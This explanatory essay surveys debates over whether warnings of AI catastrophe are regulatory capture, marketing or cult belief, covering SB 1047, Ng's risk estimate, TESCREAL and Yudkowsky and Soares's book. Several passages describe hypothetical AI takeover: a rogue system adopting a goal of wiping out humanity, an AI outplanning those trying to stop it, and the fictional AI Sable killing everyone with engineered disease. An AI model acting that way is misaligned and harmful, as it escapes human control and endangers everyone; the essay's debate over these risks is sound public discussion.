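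Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he said governments should start discussing superintelligent AI early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". Geoffrey Hinton's reply to Ng was stronger. He said he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. LeCun answered that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

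LeCun treated Hinton and Bengio as Baptists when he used the word "inadvertently". That was fairer to them, but it meant profit could not explain why the two best-known scientists giving the warning believed it. LeCun had an interest of his own, because his employer, Meta, released its Llama models openly and stood to lose from restrictions on open source. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* argued that someone so eminent could choose his employer, so his statements should reflect his own beliefs. That seems right, and it applies even more clearly to Hinton, who had given up his job.

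Ng also argued that the danger was small. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he repeated that large companies wanted to "pull up the ladder" behind them, and then estimated the chance that AI would take over and cause human extinction within a century. He put the probability that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity below 0.1 percent. He put the probability that the other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it below 1 percent, and the probability that the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone also below 1 percent. Multiplied together, these upper limits come to 1 in 10 million.

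Ng called the figures hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable. Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If one leading system has a hidden flaw, others that companies built in much the same way may share it, and then the chance that they fail to stop the first system could be far above 1 percent. Raising all three figures to 10 percent gives 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Ng's answer. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the figures chosen, but a person who disagrees with it can at least say which number they would change, and it is much harder to be that specific about a claim about motives.

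### Donors in Washington

Politico reported another route to influence that month, in which Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans to license AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings and described them as Silicon Valley "trying to sway government officials quietly from the inside". The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay for such fellows.

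A former OpenAI employee was working as a fellow for Senator Blumenthal, who wanted the kind of licences that OpenAI's head had requested. This is the closest thing to regulatory capture in this account, but it doesn't show that the fellow shaped the licensing plan, or did so for OpenAI's benefit.

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. It also linked many of the new policy groups to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. On this evidence the donors look more like well-funded Baptists, who believe in the cause, than bootleggers, who profit from it. It was still reasonable to object to one school of thought having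 so much access to legislators, whether or not any company profited. Companies had plenty of access too. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro.

### Who supported and opposed SB 1047

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was a better test of the accusation because companies had to take a position on actual legislation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote it to cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train and expensive modifications of them. Their developers would have to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps to prevent it, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) pointed out that the bill did not require a licence, although Altman had recommended one.

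Most large AI companies opposed this bill. If they were using fear to shut out small companies, they should have welcomed it or asked for a stricter one. OpenAI's chief strategy officer wrote that it would slow progress and that regulation should come from the federal government, The Verge reported. Google thanked Governor Gavin Newsom after he vetoed it in September. The Chamber of Progress, which represents Amazon, Meta and Google, campaigned for the veto, partly with an AI-generated rock song about "the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Altman and Hassabis had both signed the CAIS statement, but neither of their companies backed the bill, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored.

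Anthropic refused to support the original bill. Wiener then dropped a proposed oversight division and a provision that would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. After these changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, endorsed the bill, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. So did Hinton, Bengio and more than 125 actors and other entertainers, who had no AI company to protect.

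The record is strong evidence against the idea that the leading companies wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. It fits the other accusation much better, because OpenAI could keep asking for federal regulation while opposing the state bill, and Congress meanwhile passed nothing comparable.

The bill's critics had an argument about small firms that the $100 million threshold did not fully address. Many startups build on open models that large companies release. Ng argued in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that the threat of legal action would discourage large companies from sharing their models, so the bill could hurt startups without applying to them. Wiener had limited the problem by removing developers' duty to shut down models they no longer controlled. But developers would still have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm before releasing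 a model, and precautions are less reliable when anyone can alter the model.

Ng also objected to judging risk by a model's size, which he compared to regulating electric motors by horsepower. He preferred to regulate applications, with stricter requirements for those that reach more people, partly to spare startups, which the $100 million threshold also spared.

### Hypothetical, theoretical and science fiction

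The formal letters against SB 1047 used milder words than "science fiction". Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, criticised the bill's focus on "hypothetical existential risks" in the letter that Wiener was answering. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) quotes a joint letter in which business groups called the harms in the bill, including mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, "theoretical". KQED reported that prominent industry figures, many of whom had raised safety concerns themselves, were now dismissing those worries as science fiction, but that was the reporter's description, not a quotation.

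Wiener complained that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers", a usually scornful name for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely, and accused them of "science fiction" fears in the style of *Terminator*. He replied that the bill focused on dangers such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on the electric grid, not on such scenarios. Ng still used the phrase in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter he wrote in The Batch for Halloween 2024, where he warned against "science-fiction dangers". The same letter listed the rewards for spreading fear, such as attention, investment and burdens on competitors, and cited what he considered a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB 1047.

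Calling a risk "hypothetical" is easier to defend than calling it "science fiction", but it is a weaker objection, because every disaster that has not yet happened is hypothetical. Legislators still have to decide which ones are likely enough, or bad enough, to justify measures to prevent them.

### Sacks, Anthropic and the super PAC

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The essay begins with a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds harmless objects. Clark argued that with AI, the light reveals a real creature that its makers do not fully understand. Sacks also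 blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's lighter successor to SB 1047, and that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good answer to concerns about startups. Anthropic might still gain a smaller advantage, since a duty to publish safety plans adds little work for a company that already publishes them and more for a large rival that does not.

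The super PAC Leading the Future is further evidence against the accusation. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and it supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. If OpenAI's leaders were spreading fear to get strict laws, one of them was also paying to prevent those laws. The super PAC is also an attempt by an industry to shape its own rules, but it does not rely on fear of extinction.

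### What a motive does and does not show

A speaker's motive for giving a warning affects how strong the warning is as testimony, though it doesn't make the warning false. Testimony is good evidence only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it if it were false.

If an AI executive has something to gain from warning of catastrophe, the warning is weaker evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the executive would give the warning with a probability of 80 percent if the danger were real and 60 percent if it were not, because the warning is useful either way. Hearing it should then multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by 80/60, or about 1.3. Suppose that a researcher with no financial stake would give the same warning with a probability of 60 percent if the danger were real and 20 percent if it were not. That warning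 should multiply the odds by 3.

Reassurance from people with a financial interest deserves the same skepticism. Andreessen wrote that anyone who takes a salary or grants to foster AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger", but his own firm invests in AI startups. TIME noted that the firm had also invested in the $1 billion startup of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047. Ng ran a fund called AI Fund. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have all played down the danger, and their companies have a great deal to gain from AI.

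None of this refutes Ng's calculation or LeCun's doubts about language models, which other people can check. Ng came to much the same conclusion in his Halloween letter, where he listed the incentives for fearmongering but wrote that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess" and that he preferred to argue about the merits of a policy.

### The charge in 2026

The accusation returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. That goes further than Andreessen did, because a hoax requires people who know the story is false, and Andreessen thought many of the believers were sincere.

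That October, the science writer Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story on everyone else. Ball thought the industry had exploited both a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and the public's habit of deferring to technologists. This extends the idea of capture from regulators to the public imagination. But Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include those of Bostrom and Hawking, which predate OpenAI.

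*Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) first appeared in Stoller's newsletter two days after Coxon resigned. Stoller wrote that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation in the trillions of dollars. Coxon's case fits this theory poorly, because a company about to sell shares has little reason to want a departing employee to call it irresponsible in front of millions of people. But Stoller also granted that the technology was improving and that some dangerous events had happened. His main conclusion, that AI companies should not write their own rules, does not depend on anyone having engineered a panic, and a reader who believes Coxon has more reason to agree with it.

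## Is concern about AI catastrophe a cult?

Other critics accept that people who warn of AI catastrophe are sincere, but say their belief is like a religious one. This comparison is as old as the science-fiction charge. Jaron Lanier made it in his answer to Musk and Hawking, published on 14 November 2014, a few days after Rodney Brooks told his readers to relax.

Lanier, a computer scientist, thought that technical people who had given up traditional religion were rebuilding it without noticing. In their version, the singularity replaced the end of days, and superintelligence replaced a god who runs the world and inspires "terrified awe". He compared the owners of the biggest computers to priests, who lived off work that people believed they were doing for a god. His example was machine translation, which works by matching new text against millions of examples from human translators. Companies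 need fresh examples every day, because news and slang change, but they don't pay the translators for them. Lanier argued that people who see the program as a mind overlook these translators.

Lanier thought that people who welcomed the idea of computers taking over had accepted the same myth as people who were horrified by it. He also thought the myth distracted people from the real danger. If somebody worked out how to print cheap assassination drones, he wrote, it would make no difference whether teenagers or an AI sent them out, so society should deal with the drones and forget about the algorithm. That is reasonable as long as the AI is no cleverer than the teenagers. But Bostrom was worried about an AI that could outplan whoever was trying to stop it, and in that case it matters a great deal who controls the drones. Stuart Russell's argument about optimisation in *Of myths and moonshine*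 (2014), his reply to Lanier, did not depend on a myth either. Lanier's complaint about the translators' pay holds whether or not superintelligence is possible.

### From a comparison to an accusation

Lanier wrote of a rich and influential "subculture" but did not name a movement. Later critics named both the rationalist community and effective altruism. Rationalists try to reason more accurately and make better decisions, and their community grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and a founder of MIRI. Effective altruism is behind many of the donors and policy groups in Washington, and some of its members decided that preventing an AI catastrophe was one of the best ways to do good.

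The accusation predates ChatGPT. In a Spectator review of Tom Chivers's 2019 book about the rationalists, Steven Poole asked whether they were another millenarian movement, expecting the world to end soon, or a "sex cult", as one sceptic had put it. He answered that people might still need to take them seriously, as they would the possibility of an asteroid strike.

Yann LeCun used the word much more broadly. TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun* reports in its introduction that he had dismissed existential fears as akin to an "apocalyptic cult". Marc Andreessen's essay of that June also used the word "cult". In the interview itself, LeCun argued as an engineer that nobody would put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that airliners had become safe through decades of fine tuning. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process.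 Those deaths show the weakness of the comparison, because people who fear superintelligence think the first serious failure might leave nobody to learn from it. TIME also asked LeCun why he disagreed with Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had shared the Turing Award. He did not accuse Hinton of joining a cult, but said that Hinton overrated language models and wrongly assumed that an intelligent machine would want to take over.

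In 2024 the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres added a historical argument to the accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper in the journal First Monday. TESCREAL stands for seven outlooks, including rationalism, effective altruism, transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to exceed human limits) and longtermism (the belief that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics). Gebru and Torres traced all seven back to the eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the same title, says they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and financial ties between organisations, and histories of eugenics. They found that the old movement and the new ones share a preoccupation with IQ and an eschatology,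 or belief about the end of the world, in which superintelligence brings either paradise or doom. In their view this belief drives the race to build superintelligence, and talk of safety helps the companies in the race avoid blame for harm they already do.

The historical link to eugenics is a poor guide to whether the danger is real. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's own institute, DAIR, links to an article about how eugenics shaped statistics, and nobody gives up statistics for that reason. Discriminatory attitudes among people working on AI today would be serious, but mainly as a reason to worry about what they build and for whom.

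Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objected that the seven outlooks are not one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay are responsible for deaths. Brennan conceded that the two share assumptions that outsiders find odd, such as that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars, and compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thought the real disagreement was factual. Someone who believes that AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it without needing an unusual philosophy. For example, according to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, despite being a leading critic of the movement.

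Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, made a related case in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He attacked what he called the religion of technological salvation, and Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* lists Altman, Musk, Andreessen and Yudkowsky among his targets. Becker also argued from physics and engineering, writing that the growth of computing power would end, as other exponential trends have, and that scientists still understand very little about how the brain works. Grossman (2025), reviewing the book, reports Becker's conclusion that human-level AI is at best a long way off. Becker's case depends heavily on this older claim, because the resemblance between believers in superintelligence and a church would matter much less if superintelligence were likely to arrive soon.

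### The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods, and that governments should stop anyone from doing so, by military strikes if necessary. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that wipes out humanity with engineered disease, which made the science-fiction charge easy to revive.

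The journalist James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, described the book as partly "third-rate sci-fi". He noted that the sceptics in its parables tend to scoff at a wiser character shortly before dying horribly. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, called the book science fiction as much as polemic, and called the rationalists and their offshoots "an often racist cult". Watkins thought Yudkowsky was really writing about death, and quoted him on his grief for a brother who died at 19. But Watkins admitted to not knowing the answer to the book's main question, whether AI would one day kill everybody.

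James Ball had a better objection, which doesn't depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's ties to other rationalists. He thought their book explained well how current models work and how little anyone understands their reasoning. But he objected that it then argued that a much more advanced AI could easily kill everyone, without showing why safeguards would have to fail along the way.

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cited Yudkowsky's record, including his old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* went further and treated the book's correctness as the only question that mattered.

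### What "cult" could mean

Critics use "cult" to mean a belief that resembles a religious one, a tightly knit community, or a group that controls its members. They have good evidence for the first two but little evidence of control.

Concern about AI catastrophe resembles religion in that both have an end time, a being of enormous power and a hope of salvation. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* sets AI doomers beside a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. That record is a good reason to distrust exact dates and great confidence. It is weaker evidence about the risk itself, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction to the list.

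Much of the evidence for a close community comes from a New York Times essay by Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. Ara republished the essay as *Will AI lead us to extinction* (2026). Some rationalists moved into shared houses around San Francisco, where they discussed AI safety and experimented with polyamory and psychedelics. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to their first major investor. At OpenAI, Greg Brockman reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's texts.

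Such close ties make the members' agreement weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one person's warning doubles a listener's odds that the danger is real. Warnings from five people who had each worked it out separately would multiply the odds by 32, but if all five had taken the idea from the same blog without checking it, their warnings together would only double the odds. So a listener should not be very impressed that a hundred rationalists agree about AI.

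But the concern extends well beyond the rationalists. Bengio and Hinton came to it from outside that community, after careers building the technology. Poole had already described Russell as "not among the cultists". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with Bengio, Hinton and Russell about why they were still worried. Many of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys shared the concern, and probably few of them belonged to the rationalist community.

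Control over members is the hardest of the three to show. Sociologists mostly avoid the word "cult" because it is an insult, and prefer "new religious movement". Researchers who do use it usually mean a group with a leader whom members may not question, heavy demands on their lives and harsh consequences for dissent or leaving. James Ball mentions one group that fits much of this description, an extremist rationalist cult around an activist known as Ziz, which people have linked to a string of murders and suicides. It was a small offshoot, though, and its crimes are weak evidence of how the thousands of other people who read the same writings behave. Torres, who left longtermism, has received death threats, which would count as a harsh consequence of leaving if the movement had encouraged them. Brennan condemned the threats and argued that no thinker in the movement, major or minor, supports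 harassment.

The wider community argues with its leaders in public. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, who had read millions of words of AI safety debate, called the new book "significantly less coherent" than its authors' earlier work. Aaronson, in a blog post that shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, announced that he would debate Soares at a rationalist conference on whether a system's intelligence leaves its goals open, one of the main premises of the case. Members' estimates of the risk also differ widely. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Scott Alexander, probably the best-known rationalist blogger, has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Brockman, after leading that reading group, gave money to a super PAC that supports light regulation of AI.

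Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has a central figure but no standard argument that a critic can answer. This is a fair complaint from critics who want an argument to answer, but it weakens the cult charge, because a cult would normally have a doctrine. The political scientist David Karpf wrote in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* that rationalism "isn't exactly a cult, but it's not not a cult", and the evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion.

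### Sincere believers or salesmen

The cult charge returned in September 2026 with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Solnit (2026) recounts in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some people suggested it was one anyway. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then confirmed that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" what Coxon had described. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quoted Hubinger and blamed a "futurist eschatology" in which superintelligence either heals the world or destroys it.

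Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, also accepted that the insiders "do believe what they are saying". He called them ideologues and said that their careers, fortunes and romances were all tied to one community, so outsiders had no reason to share their belief. He was wrong to add that rationalists naturally oppose government regulation, since Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down the whole enterprise by force.

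In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) used "the cult of AI" mainly for billionaires such as Musk, who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Watkins had used "cult" for a subculture whose most famous member wants to stop them from building it. If the word applies to both groups, calling either one a cult can't explain why it holds its particular view of the danger.

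The cult charge also conflicts with the marketing charge. Cult members are sincere believers, whereas the marketing charge is that companies cynically exaggerate the danger to sell their products or to get laws that suit them. Each charge can be true of different people, and Karpf divided them roughly by rank. He thought the researchers were sincere, while Altman, Musk and Amodei would say whatever served their immediate interests.

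The employees describe it differently. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher whom Newport quotes, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon said that executives toned down their fears for the press and expressed them in private. If the warnings were only marketing, one would expect executives to sound more alarmed in public than in private. This is testimony from two people at a few companies, and executives might also pretend to be afraid in front of staff, but it is better evidence about motives than most critics have offered.

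One person can also be both sincere and self-interested. An executive may believe that AI could kill everyone, notice that saying so impresses investors, and say it more often. Maréchal allows for this by describing the industry's hype as grounded in real beliefs. Sincere warnings can help the companies too. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argued that the doomers' campaign had made AI companies far more powerful than they deserved to be, although he shared the wish to prepare for the future.

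Critics can't consistently say that the same person is both knowingly lying and sincerely deluded about the same claim. A critic who uses both President Trump's word "hoax" and Karpf's account has to say which people each one describes.

Newport and Karpf didn't believe the prophecy, but they still wanted to constrain the companies. Newport doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, but he wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to stop racing to build agents that can hack computers for days without supervision. Karpf wanted to slow the whole industry by opposing its data centres.
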